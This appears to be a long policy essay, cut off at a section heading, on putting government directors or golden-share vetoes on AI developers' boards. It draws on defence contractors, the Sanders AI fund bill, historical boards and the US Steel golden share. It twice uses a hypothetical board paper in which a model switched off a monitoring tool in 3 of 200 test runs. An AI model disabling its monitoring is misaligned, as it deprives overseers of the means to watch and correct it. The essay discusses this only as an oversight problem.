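A government can put one of its own officials on a company's board, appoint a private citizen, or let shareholders choose a director and keep the right to reject their choice. Whether an engineer would confide in the director depends partly on who that person is. In each case, the director needs enough votes to block a decision, and needs to know whose interests to serve when those of the company and the public conflict.

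### Officials, appointees and approved directors

A serving regulator would bring the most authority to a board. An official from an agency that oversees AI would know about problems at other developers and have colleagues who can issue orders. But the agency might later have to investigate its own official's vote. Executives would also be tempted to treat every board paper as a regulatory filing and have lawyers write it.

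A private person whom the government appoints, such as a retired engineer, avoids part of this problem, because the agency would not be investigating its own employee. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, called for something similar in December 2023, soon after OpenAI dismissed and reinstated Altman. He told the Guardian that AI companies must have independent board members who represent the "interests of society" (*'Guardrails are missing' AI firms need democratic oversight, says top expert*, Milmo 2023). Society can't meet to instruct such a director or vote to dismiss one, so a lot depends on who appoints the director and who can remove them.

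The government has the least formal say when it only approves a person whom shareholders have chosen. That person is not, strictly, a government director. The United States has long used this arrangement at foreign-owned defence contractors, where it gives the government more influence than a right of refusal might suggest.

### Outside directors at defence contractors

Foreign investors own many companies that do classified work for the American government. A foreign owner could try to obtain the secrets or disrupt the work, so a company that wants to keep its security clearance has to limit the owner's influence. It can do this partly by putting outside directors on its board, who must be American citizens with a security clearance and no earlier ties to the company.

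In *The Corporate Governance of National Security*, Verstein (2018) counted 393 companies with such directors, who held a majority on most of those boards. The government doesn't publish the companies' names, so Verstein relied on freedom of information requests, archives and interviews. By comparison, the 2008 financial crisis bailouts led to only about 26 government appointments to boards.

The investors nominate an outside director, and a Pentagon agency approves or rejects the nominee. Most nominees have had careers in the military or intelligence, partly because companies expect the agency to accept a former admiral. These directors are very hard to remove, because shareholders need the agency's consent and must find a successor it will accept. A former senior official told Verstein that a company would need a reason "like literally never showing up to a board meeting", and could not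 recall any removals in five years. Brower and Capito (2025), in *Navigating Foreign Ownership Mitigation in the Commercial Space Era*, warn that an outside director whom a company tries to remove may complain to the government about improper control.

These directors also see information that some of their colleagues cannot. The foreign owner can often put its own people on the board, but they are not allowed to see classified information, even when they need it to understand the company's business risks. The cleared directors and managers form a security committee, which tells the agency about breaches, changes in senior staff and planned mergers. An AI law could similarly guarantee certain directors access to safety tests and incident reports, including ones that investors' representatives do not see.

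How much control the owner loses depends on the agreement. DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements*, a guide from the agency that now runs the programme, describes two main types for companies under foreign control. Under a special security agreement, the owner keeps its rights while outside directors monitor its decisions. Under a proxy agreement, the owner hands those rights to American citizens the agency has approved. These proxy holders elect the board, including themselves, and the owner keeps a say only in a few matters such as mergers and bankruptcy. Even a social meeting between the owner and the company requires a written report.

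Verstein found mixed results for security and thought the cost often made the system a poor choice. One director said that a $2 billion company had spent $30 million to ensure that an unclassified contract did not indirectly undermine its classified ones. The system also encourages a cosy relationship between the agency and the contractors, since both draw on the same small circle of former officials.

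Trustworthy people may also lack the expertise to run the company. During the Second World War, the federal official in charge of enemy property concluded that Ernst Halbach, who ran the chemical company General Dyestuff, was a front for the Germans, and had him replaced. The new managers did badly, and the government soon brought Halbach back as a consultant. He was then in effect running the company again, on a higher salary than its chief executive. An AI developer would pose the same problem, because the people who understand a frontier model best tend to work for its developer or a rival, or own shares in one.

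In a 2018 white paper, *Partnering With Outside Directors & Proxy Holders To Strengthen FOCI Boards* (FOCI stands for foreign ownership, control or influence), the Pentagon's Defense Security Service said it expected these directors to visit sites, talk to security staff between board meetings and contact the agency without waiting to be asked. It planned to reject nominees who already sat on more than three other boards. This is much more demanding than reading papers four times a year, and a government director at an AI developer would probably need to do at least as much, with help from technical staff.

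This arrangement might not transfer easily to AI. A defence contractor accepts outside directors because it would otherwise lose its classified work, while most AI developers could survive without government contracts. The outside directors at a defence contractor also have a narrower task, which is mainly to protect secrets and prevent foreign influence. They can usually tell whether a secret has leaked, which is much easier than judging whether an AI model is safe enough to release.

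### How many seats make a veto

Suppose a board has n directors, g of whom represent the government, and a motion needs q votes to pass. If all the government directors vote no, at most n − g directors can vote yes. The government directors can therefore block a motion by themselves only if n − g is less than q.

On a nine-member board where five votes carry a motion, the government needs five seats to block one. Five seats are a majority, so it could also pass motions. If the company's charter requires six votes, four government directors are enough to block a motion, and if it requires eight, two are enough. A single director can block one only if the vote has to be unanimous.

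| Directors | Votes needed to pass a motion | Government directors needed to block alone | Government directors needed to pass a motion alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 9 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| 10 | 6 | 5 | 6 |

These figures assume that everyone attends. When some directors stay away, Delaware's default rule requires fewer votes.

When the government appoints five of a board's ten directors, either side can veto any motion by voting together. If the chair has a casting vote, whoever chooses the chair controls the board. Shareholders have this control on Germany's evenly divided boards.

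A high voting threshold is a clumsy way to give the government a veto, because it gives other directors one too. If a motion needs eight of nine votes, any two directors can block it. Two government directors could stop a merger, but two investors' representatives could also stop the company from hiring more security staff. A charter that required the government directors' consent for a short list of decisions would be more precise.

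Blocking also works only on decisions that need the board's approval. If a chief executive can release a model without asking the board, the government directors would have to pass a motion to stop the release, for which they need the larger numbers in the last column. On the board of ten, five government directors could block a sale of the company but would need one more vote to halt a release.

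A government with one or two seats on a nine-member board that decides by majority has no veto, but its votes sometimes matter. If it holds two seats and the other seven directors split four to three in favour of a motion, the government directors can defeat the motion by both voting against it. If the others split five to two in favour, the motion passes however the government directors vote.

One or two seats give the government information and a voice on the board. A government director can ask why nobody has explained an odd test result and insist that the minutes record the question. If someone later accuses the other directors of carelessness, they can hardly claim that nobody told them about the result. But executives can respond by settling difficult matters before the meeting, and a lone director may never find out.

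### Whom the director serves

A government director who reads in a board paper that a model switched off a monitoring tool in 3 of 200 test runs may want to warn the agency that appointed them. The company may want to keep the result private until its engineers can explain it. The director owes a duty of loyalty to the company, and directors normally keep board discussions confidential.

Defence contractors have faced this conflict for decades, and official accounts still differ on whom their outside directors serve. An older review by GAO, Congress's audit office, described them as representing the Defense Department's interests. A standard agreement that Verstein obtained goes further by purporting to override the duties these directors would owe under state law. It lets them satisfy those duties only by acting in what they believe to be the national interest. Verstein points out that,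 in theory, they would have to support a trivial gain in security even at outrageous expense to the company.

The agency's own white paper, by contrast, reminds boards of their fiduciary duties to shareholders and tells them to be ready to "serve multiple masters". DCSA's *FOCI Roles and Responsibilities* asks directors to serve the company's best interests in a way that is consistent with national security. These standards lead to different decisions when the safe choice is more expensive, which is when an AI developer's government director would most need guidance. A contract between a company and an agency also probably cannot cancel duties that state law imposes, so a federal statute would be a firmer basis for overriding them.

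A statute would also have to specify what the director may report. Outside directors at defence contractors can report concerns about the foreign owner to the agency, and the company knows this when it signs. An AI law could likewise require government directors to report serious safety incidents and unexplained test results, but keep product plans and trade secrets confidential. Without such a list, a director might report nothing for fear of a lawsuit, or might report everything, and executives who expected that would have a reason to withhold information from the board.

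Defence contractors pay their outside directors' legal costs in advance if someone sues them, so those directors face little personal risk. Having outside directors can also protect a contractor's owner from liability. In a 2013 case, people sued a security contractor and its foreign parent company. The parent escaped liability even though it was the sole owner and two of its own directors sat on the contractor's board. The court reasoned that the parent's agreement with the government left it too little influence over the contractor. If government directors controlled an AI subsidiary, its parent could try the same defence after an accident. If it succeeded, the victims would have one fewer company with money to sue.

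### The Sanders bill

The fullest proposal for government directors at AI companies is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825). It covers companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI, including makers of chips and advanced robots and operators of large data centres. A developer counts if its model took at least 10^25 computing operations to train. The Treasury would adjust this threshold every year as training methods improve.

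Each company would pay a one-time tax in new shares, enough to give the public half of the company. American Action Forum explains that a company with 100 shares would have to create another 100 and give them to the government. The government would pay nothing for them. An investor who owned 10 of the original shares would then own 5% of the company instead of 10%. Whenever the company later issued shares, for instance to pay staff, it would have to give the fund an equal number so that the government's stake would not shrink.

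A seven-member commission would manage the shares. The president would appoint the members with the Senate's consent, choosing four from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and three from lists by the Speaker of the House. Five of the seats would be for people who represent or have experience in labour, fund management, AI, privacy, and public safety or national security. No more than four members could belong to one party. Commissioners would serve five years, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

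The commission would then choose "qualified individuals" for the companies' boards. They would be private appointees rather than serving regulators, because the bill bars anyone on an AI company's board from being a commissioner. Another clause is not quite consistent with this, since it requires a yearly report on the actions of "each commissioner serving on the board of directors" of an AI company.

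The bill resolves the conflict of duties in the public's favour. Representatives must advance the commission's goals "even where doing so conflicts with the financial interests of the company". Their immunity from suit extends to decisions of the whole board that advance those goals, so it also protects ordinary directors who vote with the government. The bill covers information much less fully. It requires the commission to publish its shareholder votes every quarter, but has no rule on what a representative may tell the commission about a board meeting.

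The bill's text also doesn't fix or cap the number of seats. The commission must use its shares to elect as many representatives as they allow, and with half the shares it could elect much more than half the board. Under Delaware's default rule, the candidates with the most votes win. Suppose a company has one class of shares, and the holders of 80% of the privately owned half vote. The fund would cast 50% of all possible votes and everyone else 40%, so the fund could fill every seat. A court might read the bill more narrowly.

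At companies with special classes of shares, the fund could end up with much less power on the board. It would receive half of every class, apparently including the one that lets Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elect four of the company's seven directors. If the trust and the commission backed different candidates for those four seats, their votes would tie and the sitting directors would stay on. If the commission won the other three seats, it would have three of the seven votes, one short of what it needs to block a motion, despite owning half the company. At OpenAI, the Foundation, which has the sole right to appoint directors, would have to share that right with the commission.

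The bill could weaken OpenAI's existing safeguards in another way. It would require covered companies to separate from any business outside AI within 90 days, which would take Google DeepMind out of Alphabet and give it its own board. But the same provision would bar AI companies from sharing a director with any organisation that isn't an AI company. Taken literally, this would force anyone who sits on both the OpenAI Foundation's board and the company's board to leave one of them.

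The bill had no cosponsors on 19 June 2026, the day after Sanders introduced it, according to Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026). Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* said it was unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. In late August the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) still listed it as a proposal and said that companies or their shareholders might challenge its constitutionality. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

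A public stake has wider support than this bill does. President Trump has spoken favourably of one, and Altman told Sanders that the public should have equity in AI companies but that he couldn't support 50%, as Fortune (2026) reported. A smaller stake would still pay dividends but might not be enough to elect a director. Sanders considers control essential. He told the Associated Press (2026) that the public needs "a significant seat at the table", and he wants it to be able to "stand up and say no" to harmful developments.

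### Retaliation, cronyism and a common agenda

American Action Forum objects that the other directors might vote for a government proposal they think is bad for the company, because they fear retaliation from an administration that can hurt the company in other ways.

The bill's main defence is the commission's independence, which is weaker than it looks. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, promises lists of "bipartisan names" from Congress. Under the bill, however, the majority leaders of the two chambers write every list. They must consult senior committee members from both parties for five seats, but not for the chair or vice-chair. When one party controls the presidency and both chambers, as the Republicans did in June 2026, its leaders would write all the lists and its president would choose from them.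 That party could hold no more than four of the seven seats, but four is a majority. All seven terms would also begin at about the same time, so they would tend to expire together and let one president replace almost the whole commission.

Sanders replied to worries about control by telling reporters that the commission's decisions "will be accountable to the public, which we do not have right now". That criticism is fair, because voters now have no say over a release. His bill would let the president choose the commissioners. But when an interviewer asked about Trump's interest in AI stakes, Sanders said he had no great confidence that the president would do the right thing (Common Dreams, 2026).

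Publishing the votes would help only a little, because the quarterly record would cover how the commission voted its shares, and a threat would more likely come in a phone call to a chief executive. The immunity clause makes abuse harder to challenge, because a representative could defend a punitive vote as an attempt to protect workers. But an administration doesn't need a board seat to punish a company. ABC has no government directors, and its dispute with the FCC put eight of its station licences at risk.

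The opposite danger is cronyism, in which the government and the company become too close. American Action Forum expects companies to use the government's representatives to lobby for rules that keep out new competitors, or to gain an advantage in winning public contracts. The bill has real protections against this at the level of the commission. Commissioners may not own shares in AI companies, have worked for one in the previous two years, or work for one within five years of leaving. The fund may not bail out a failing AI company.

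None of those personal restrictions applies to the representatives, who would sit in the boardroom. A representative could own the company's shares and take a job there the week after leaving the board. This looks like an oversight, and a few lines could fix it. The government's financial interest is harder to remove. The fund would own half of each of today's leading companies and pay the commission's running costs from its own assets and income. It would therefore lose money if a new competitor took business from those companies. It would also lose money if a court awarded damages to people harmed by a company's model, since the public would bear half the loss.

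Some critics on the left share the worry about ties to the companies. The economist Dean Baker thinks AI is probably in a bubble and that the fund would pass more public money to AI billionaires. Sanders answers that the public can't lose, because it would get the shares for nothing. Free shares would remove the purchase cost, but not the temptation to protect the companies once the public depends on their dividends. Baker prefers higher corporate taxes and stricter antitrust enforcement. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, Schneier is more interested in AI that public institutions build themselves, which could compete with companies and so press them to behave responsibly.

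American Action Forum points out that section 8 of the Clayton Act, a federal antitrust law, bars one person from being a director of two competing companies. The commission could comply by sending different people to each board, but that would only partly answer the objection about a common agenda. A representative at one developer could still pass the developer's release date to the commission, which could use it when advising a representative at a rival.

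The bill's ban on coordination doesn't clearly prevent this. It limits how the commission uses the rights attached to its shares, but it may not cover a representative's vote in a board meeting, let alone a conversation afterwards. Congress could forbid representatives from discussing one company's plans with anyone responsible for another. That would protect competition, but the commission might then fail to notice that two developers had found the same dangerous fault in their models.

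## What happened when officials and employees sat on company boards

Congress put government directors on the board of a private company as early as 1816, so the idea behind the Sanders bill has a long record. Most of that record is discouraging, but it comes from a handful of prominent companies, several of them already in trouble or in conflict with the government. Economists have measured the effects of employee directors in Germany much more carefully, though they studied wages and investment rather than safety.

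### The Second Bank of the United States

The Second Bank of the United States was a private company that held the federal government's money and issued many of the country's banknotes. The government owned a fifth of its shares. The president appointed five of the 25 directors with the Senate's consent and could remove them (Froomkin, *Reinventing the Government Corporation*, 1995). The other shareholders elected the remaining 20.

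President Andrew Jackson wanted to get rid of the Bank, and in late 1833 his Treasury Secretary, Roger Taney, stopped depositing public money there. Taney gave Congress his reasons in the Treasury Department's *Report from the Secretary of the Treasury*. One was that the Bank had moved many of its most important decisions from the board to an "exchange committee". The Bank's president, Nicholas Biddle, had first joined the board as a government director in 1819. He picked the committee's members, and since the start of 1833 he had picked none of the government directors. The committee made some loans before most of the board had heard of them.

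The government directors had more success examining the accounts. In 1833 Jackson asked them to look into the Bank's spending on printing, and they replied in a *Report of the Government Directors of the Bank of the United States*. According to Taney, they found that the board had let Biddle spend whatever he liked on publications defending the Bank, without vouchers to show where the money went. Some of these publications attacked officials who opposed renewing its charter. The government directors had only five of the 25 votes, so they could report the spending but not stop it. Taney could act because the government was the Bank's largest customer, with almost $10 million on deposit in October 1833.

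Taney was a party to the quarrel, and a year later the Senate Committee on Finance reached the opposite conclusion, finding no concealment. The senators found that the exchange committee dated from 1817 and that the government directors of the time had voted to create it. The board had the record of the committee's domestic business before it whenever it met to consider loans, and any director could ask to see the book on foreign business. The senators may well have been right about the books, but directors who read about a loan after the Bank had made it could no longer vote against it. At best, the board could demand more security or insist on repayment when the loan fell due.

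The Senate was not neutral either. In February 1834 it refused by 24 votes to 20 to confirm Henry Gilpin as a government director (Voteview's *23rd Congress > Senate > Vote 11*). It rejected four of Jackson's nominees in all, and The Spectator reported in June that he would name no others. The Bank's own directors claimed that soon after Jackson's election the administration pressed them to run the Bank with his party's views in mind, and set out to ruin it when they refused (The Spectator, January 1834).

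In January 1835 the Senate asked Jackson for any report in which a government director had told him about the Bank's dealings with Senator George Poindexter. In *Special Message*, Jackson recalled his earlier objections to such requests. Senators evidently feared that he was using the board seats to look into their private finances. An AI developer holds far more private information about its customers than the Bank did, so the episode bears on what a government director there should be free to report.

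### Union Pacific and Comsat

The Union Pacific built the eastern part of the first transcontinental railway with federal loans and land. In the Pacific Railway Act of 1864, the U.S. Congress gave the government five seats on the company's board, alongside 15 directors elected by the stockholders. The Act also addressed a problem seen at the Bank by requiring the company to put a government director on every committee. It required the government directors to inspect the line and answer questions from the Secretary of the Interior. They reported their findings to the Secretary in writing, in a series published as *Reports of the government directors of the Union Pacific Railroad Company*.

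These rights did not protect the public's money. The company's insiders overpaid Crédit Mobilier, a construction firm they owned, and sold its shares cheaply to members of Congress. One of the government directors, the congressman James Brooks, had obtained shares in his son-in-law's name, and the House of Representatives censured him in 1873. Other government directors said the rest of the board treated them "as spies and antagonists". DeMott (1977), in *Reweaving the Corporate Veil*, takes that complaint from Herman Schwartz's 1965 study in the Harvard Law Review. The study was about the directors the president appointed to the board of Comsat, a satellite company, but it also looked back at the railway.

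Congress created Comsat in 1962 to run commercial communications satellites. The law made it a for-profit company that was not, in the words of the U.S. Congress' *Creation of a Communications Satellite Corporation*, "an agency or establishment" of the government. The president appointed three of its 15 directors, telephone and telegraph companies led by AT&T elected six, and the other shareholders elected six. The telephone and telegraph companies were also Comsat's customers and competitors.

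COMSAT's three presidential seats began as a way to get a bill through the Senate, as Lee Loevinger, who then headed the Justice Department's antitrust division, recalled in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Lee Loevinger* (1985). Some senators wanted to give satellites to AT&T, while others wanted the government to own them. Loevinger suggested letting the president choose some of the directors, and he thought this did as much as anything to break the deadlock. He said these directors represented the government's interest, and he avoided the phrase "public interest" because partisans used it to mean whatever they wanted. He had no particular kind of person in mind. President Johnson chose leading figures from business (Fred Donner of General Motors), labour and education, which Loevinger considered good politics. By 1985 Loevinger thought no institutional arrangement could preserve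 a particular viewpoint.

The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 87-624* (1962) also required the president to continuously review all of Comsat's activities from outside the company. Nobody seems to have worked out what the three directors would add to this review.

### Christopher Stone's public directors

In 1975 Christopher Stone, a law professor at the University of Southern California, proposed public directors for large companies in general. In his book *Where the Law Ends*, he argued that ordinary penalties often fail to deter a large company. The fine falls on the company as a whole, the employee responsible is hard to identify, and a manager may think the risk worth taking. The board can't correct this because employees have strong reasons to keep embarrassing facts from it. The law also gave directors some reason to prefer ignorance, since Delaware's highest court had held in 1963 that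 they had no duty to look for wrongdoing without specific grounds for suspicion.

In Stone's remedy, as DeMott describes it, a federal agency would nominate public directors to fill a tenth of the seats on each large company's board, or about one seat on a nine-member board. A majority of the other directors would have to accept each nominee. They could later remove a public director by a unanimous vote, or by a two-thirds vote if they could show cause. The public director would remind the board of its legal and ethical duties, check whether bad news could travel up through the company, and listen to employees who had something to report.

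Stone knew how badly the Union Pacific's government directors had done. He blamed a poorly defined job and appointees who lacked the professional standing for it, and thought both problems could be fixed. He also believed that business attitudes had changed since the 1860s and that his other reforms would make boards more receptive.

DeMott was not persuaded. She argued that if government directors had failed at the Union Pacific, Comsat and elsewhere, the fault probably lay with the institution rather than with how they were chosen. She expected managers to meet a public director with "hostility and evasion". A law listing facts that managers must report to the board would lag behind events, and directors with so little direct knowledge of the facts might not notice when managers ignored it. She also saw no reason to deprive shareholders of a vote on whether a public director should stay.

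One of DeMott's examples suggests that a shortage of votes was not the only problem. The federal government seized General Aniline and Film, a chemical company with German owners, during the Second World War and chose its board for years afterwards. A study she cites called those boards "the epitome of ineffectiveness".

Other reformers of the 1970s proposed different ways to keep directors informed. Ralph Nader wanted each director to take charge of one subject, such as consumer protection or compliance with the law, and wanted the board to have its own staff. Melvin Eisenberg, a legal scholar, thought a separate staff would set the board against the managers. He preferred to give the board control over the outside auditors, but DeMott pointed out that auditors can't pass on what managers hide from them. Meanwhile, when the Securities and Exchange Commission sued a company for breaking the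 law, it sometimes settled on condition that outside directors become a majority of the board. In some cases a court had to approve these directors or the agency helped choose them. The settlements reached only companies already accused of breaking the law, but they gave the new directors a majority and a clear reason to be there.

### Fannie Mae's empty seats

Later experience gives some idea of whether Stone's corrections would have been enough. Fannie Mae, which buys and guarantees home loans, became a private company in 1968 but kept a public purpose. Its charter provided for 18 directors and had the U.S. president choose five of them.

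In late 2004 Fannie Mae was correcting several years of accounts, having overstated its earnings by an estimated $9 billion (National Mortgage News' *Fannie Nixes '04 Bonuses*). Presidential appointees had sat on its board for most of that period. The company's regulator, OFHEO, blamed the whole board in a 2006 special examination for being poorly informed and too deferential to its chairman. The appointees evidently did not prevent the overstatement, but neither did the directors elected by shareholders or the auditors.

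By May 2007, with the mortgage market already in trouble, all five presidential seats were vacant (Inman's *Former FBI director tapped for Fannie Mae board* (2007)). At the Federal Home Loan Banks, which lend to other lenders, the Bush administration had blocked appointments to similar seats for three years while it pressed Congress for stronger supervision of the housing lenders, and 57 seats were still empty (National Mortgage News' *FHLBank Public Interest Directors Extended*). The administration preferred a stronger supervisor to having its own people on the boards.

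On 6 September 2008, OFHEO's successor as regulator took control of Fannie Mae. By law, the board immediately lost all its powers, according to Fannie Mae's *Board of Directors*, and the regulator then appointed a new board and decided what powers it would have.

### The regulator on the board in India

India has come closest to Stone's idea of a professional director with a defined role. The Reserve Bank of India, the central bank and banking regulator, places its own nominees on the boards of state-owned banks.

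The Reserve Bank's leaders have tried to remove its nominees from the boards of state-owned banks. In August 2016 its governor, Raghuram Rajan, wrote to the government asking to withdraw them so that the Reserve Bank could be purely a regulator (Business Standard's *Conflict of interest*). His successor, Urjit Patel, made the same case to a parliamentary committee in June 2018. Patel was particularly worried about each board's management committee, which approves loans (BloombergQuint's *No RBI Nominee Should Be On Boards Of State-Owned Banks* (2018)). The Reserve Bank might later have to examine those loans.

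Members of parliament had been asking Patel about a fraud of 130 billion rupees, roughly $2 billion, at the state-owned Punjab National Bank (Business Standard). He told them that proposals put to a bank's board follow normal practice and break no law. This is a fair defence of the nominees, but it also weakens the case for giving them seats. Staff at one branch had issued guarantees without recording them in the bank's main computer system, so directors had no record of them to review.

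A review committee under P. J. Nayak, a former bank chief executive, opposed removing the Reserve Bank of India's nominees from state-owned banks' boards unless the boards first gained real power, according to Business Standard's *RBI nominee on PSB boards may be withdrawn after banks are strengthened*. In the Reserve Bank's *Report of The Committee to Review Governance of Boards of Banks* (2014), the committee found that the boards were "disempowered", that the selection of directors was increasingly compromised, and that it was hard to call any of the directors independent. On such a board, a nominee from the regulator may be one of the few people able to question a bad loan. The committee wanted the government to move its shares and its powers over the banks into a separate investment company, and to leave all regulation to the Reserve Bank.

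The government turned Patel down in 2018. In 2026 the nominees still sat on boards of up to 16 people, which often had only two or three independent directors (Business Standard).

The Reserve Bank can also add a director to the board of a private bank it is concerned about. In May 2019 it appointed R. Gandhi, one of its former deputy governors, to the board of Yes Bank. It had already found that the bank was under-reporting its bad loans, and had refused to let the chief executive stay on. In March 2020 it dismissed the whole board and limited withdrawals, and the State Bank of India led a rescue. Gandhi arrived after most of the bad loans were made, and a bank that needs an extra director is more likely than most to fail, so it would be unfair to blame him. But he was about as well qualified as a government director can be, and the Reserve Bank still had to use its supervisory powers.

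### Employee directors in Germany

These are all single cases, and nobody knows how the same companies would have done without government directors. A change in German law came much closer to an experiment. Until August 1994, most German stock corporations, even small ones, had to let employees elect a third of the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. The reform dropped this requirement for new corporations with fewer than 500 employees but kept it for existing ones.

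Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining used this break in *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021). They compared corporations founded shortly before the reform, which the law required to have employee directors, with those founded shortly after it, which were exempt. To check whether the founding date itself explained the results, they ran the same comparison on limited liability companies, which the reform did not affect. The design would fail if many founders had delayed their plans to escape the rule, but it is far stronger than simply comparing companies with and without employee directors.

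The economists found that corporations with employee directors built up more capital, both in total and per worker, and outsourced less of their production. A long-standing theory had predicted that owners would invest less once workers had some control over the returns. These corporations did not pay noticeably higher wages, and there was no clear effect on profits or borrowing costs. One possible explanation for the higher investment is that regular contact on the board lets workers and owners bargain over it or trust each other more.

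Studies from elsewhere show smaller effects. In Norway, workers at companies with employee directors earn more, but Christine Blandhol and colleagues (2020) found that this is because such companies tend to be larger and more unionised. Jäger, Schoefer and Shakked Noy reviewed the research in *What Does Codetermination Do?* (2022) and concluded that employee representation has no effect or a small positive one on most outcomes. They suspect that the laws give workers little authority. Employee directors with a third of the seats lose every vote in which the shareholders' directors vote together.

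The effects might differ when employees hold half the seats. Gary Gorton and Frank Schmid found in 2004 that German companies with equal numbers of employee and shareholder directors traded at a discount of about 31% to companies where employees held a third of the seats. But the law requires equal numbers only at companies with more than 2,000 employees, so the two groups differ in size as well as in board makeup. The careful evidence is therefore limited to minority representation at fairly small companies. It offers little basis for predicting the effects of a government fund that could elect most of a board, as S. 4825 might allow.

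The German results weaken the common objection that directors whom shareholders did not choose will deter investment, at least when those directors hold a minority of seats. They also weaken the case that such directors will transform a company. No one measured whether employee directors made products safer, which would be the purpose of an AI law. Officials would also have to learn how the company works, which employees already know when they join the board.

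### How far the record applies to AI developers

At the four American companies with presidential appointees, the government held between a fifth and just over a quarter of the seats. Its directors could ask questions but were too few to win a contested vote. Across these cases, directors also usually knew little about what was happening, for different reasons. The Bank settled business in a committee they did not sit on, Fannie Mae's directors relied on executives who were misreporting earnings, and the fraud at Punjab National Bank never reached the board. A right to sit on every committee would have helped only in the first case. At an AI developer, that right would have to cover the internal group that advises the chief executive on releases.

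It was also seldom clear to whom these directors owed loyalty. Froomkin found no law setting out whether presidential appointees to such corporations' boards have the same duties as directors elected by shareholders. Young Conaway's *The Government's giant shadow in the boardroom* (2017) argues that a government shareholder mainly wants jobs and political rewards, so its directors face conflicting obligations and disrupt the work of the others. An AI law could define the duty in advance, as the Sanders bill does, but Jackson's quarrel with the Bank suggests that what the appointing president wants can matter more.

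The sample is also skewed towards failure. Governments tend to ask for seats where they have lent money, granted a monopoly or already found something wrong, and those companies are more likely to have scandals whoever sits on the board. Historians write about the scandals, while a director who talked executives out of a bad plan would leave little trace. The outside directors at hundreds of American defence contractors have left hardly any public record. So the cases are weak evidence that government directors make things worse, but better evidence that a seat alone seldom exposes what managers want to hide, since directors failed to expose it at companies as different as a railway and a mortgage lender.

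Unlike most of these companies, AI developers were built by investors without a public charter, so the government has less of a claim to a seat than it had at Comsat, and less leverage if the company ignores its director. But a government director at an AI developer could in principle have direct access to test logs and incident reports, with technical staff to read them. None of the historical directors had anything like that, and one in 1870 had to travel the line to see whether the track existed. Researchers may never know with much confidence whether such access would be enough, because five to ten companies at the frontier will be too few to repeat the German comparison.

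## Golden shares and other government vetoes

A veto lets a government block a decision without the board votes that most of these government directors lacked. Governments have often obtained vetoes through golden shares, and can also obtain them by contract. The United States acquired its first golden share in June 2025, in the steelmaker US Steel, according to *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation* in the Harvard Law Review. A year later, OpenAI was discussing a public stake with the Trump administration that would share the company's gains but might carry no control.

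### How a veto works

Managers have to ask the veto holder for consent before making any decision listed in the charter or contract. The holder can consent, refuse, or consent with conditions.

The drafters also have to decide whether an official's silence counts as consent or refusal. If it counts as consent, the official can't object after the deadline, so the period for objecting shouldn't start until the company has handed over everything the official needs. If it counts as refusal, the official can block a decision by not replying, without giving a reason that a court could check.

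A charter can void any act taken without the government's consent. This is a strong remedy for a merger, which a court can treat as never having happened, but a much weaker one for the release of an AI model. Once a developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), nobody can recall the copies. A veto over releases therefore needs to require notice well before launch, with penalties large enough to deter developers from skipping it.

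Even a well-drafted veto can only block decisions. If a model switched off a monitoring tool in 3 of 200 test runs, as in the earlier example, an official with a veto could refuse to let the company release it, but could not order the six weeks of work that would probably explain the result, or make the company hire anyone to do it. The company might well do the work anyway, because it wants consent to sell the model. But the official has this leverage only when the company needs consent. Executives can use the model in-house without it if internal use isn't on the list of decisions that require it. If nobody at the company proposes better security, the official has no decision to block. An official who does have leverage can also use it to ask for things unrelated to safety.

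A veto over board resolutions would also not cover any release or training run that never reaches the board. Drafters can fix this by forbidding the company to act without the holder's consent, whoever inside it makes the decision, but the holder still has to find out what the company is doing.

### The US Steel charter

The Japanese company Nippon Steel announced in December 2023 that it would buy US Steel. President Biden prohibited the purchase in January 2025. President Trump ordered a new review and approved it that June, on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement and give the government a golden share. The agreement is not public, according to *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents* (Cooley, Carone and Liu, 2025). According to the law firm Cravath, the government received a single share, called Class G for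 "gold", which it cannot sell or transfer and which carries no economic benefit.

Much of the veto list is in US Steel's charter, which Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* (2025) quotes at length. Without written consent, US Steel may not:

- amend the charter, with a limited exception;
- change its name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, or move its legal home outside the United States;
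- reduce, waive or delay the investments it promised;
- close, idle or sell its Granite City plant in Illinois before 18 June 2027, or any other production site before 18 June 2035, except for temporary idling or events beyond its control;
- fail to follow the government's recommendations on trade actions;
- make a material acquisition of an American business that competes with it or its suppliers;
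- let its average spot price over six months fall below 85% of a benchmark.

The company's own summary, which Cooley and colleagues reproduce, also mentions moving production or jobs abroad and certain decisions on labour and foreign sourcing.

Some of these clauses are commands written as vetoes. If a company may not "fail to follow" a recommendation, it has to follow it, and if it may not cut a promised investment, it has to spend the money. An AI law could similarly stop a developer from cutting a security budget it had already promised, although the veto would not raise the budget if the promise had been too small. In October 2026 U.S. Steel (2026) announced that it had begun building a $1.9 billion iron plant in Arkansas, and that its board had authorised nearly $3 billion for a new strip mill. The government's veto may not have influenced either project, since a steelmaker has its own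 reasons to build plants.

Under US Steel's charter, consent must come from Donald Trump or his designee while he is president, and from the Treasury and Commerce departments under any other president. The White House said that the share belongs to whoever is president, but Spotlight PA (2025) pointed out that the wording is specific to Trump. In November 2025, Trump gave the veto to William Kimmitt, the Under Secretary of Commerce for International Trade (Trump, 2025, *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*). The share also carries the right to choose one director, and Trump chose David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer.

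Any listed act taken without written consent is void, so failing to reply has the same effect as refusing. The consent clause itself sets no deadline for a reply and requires no reasons. The president's power over the company also extends beyond the list. In *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation*, the order approving the purchase, Trump (2025) reserved the right to issue further orders whenever he judged that national security required them.

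### Granite City

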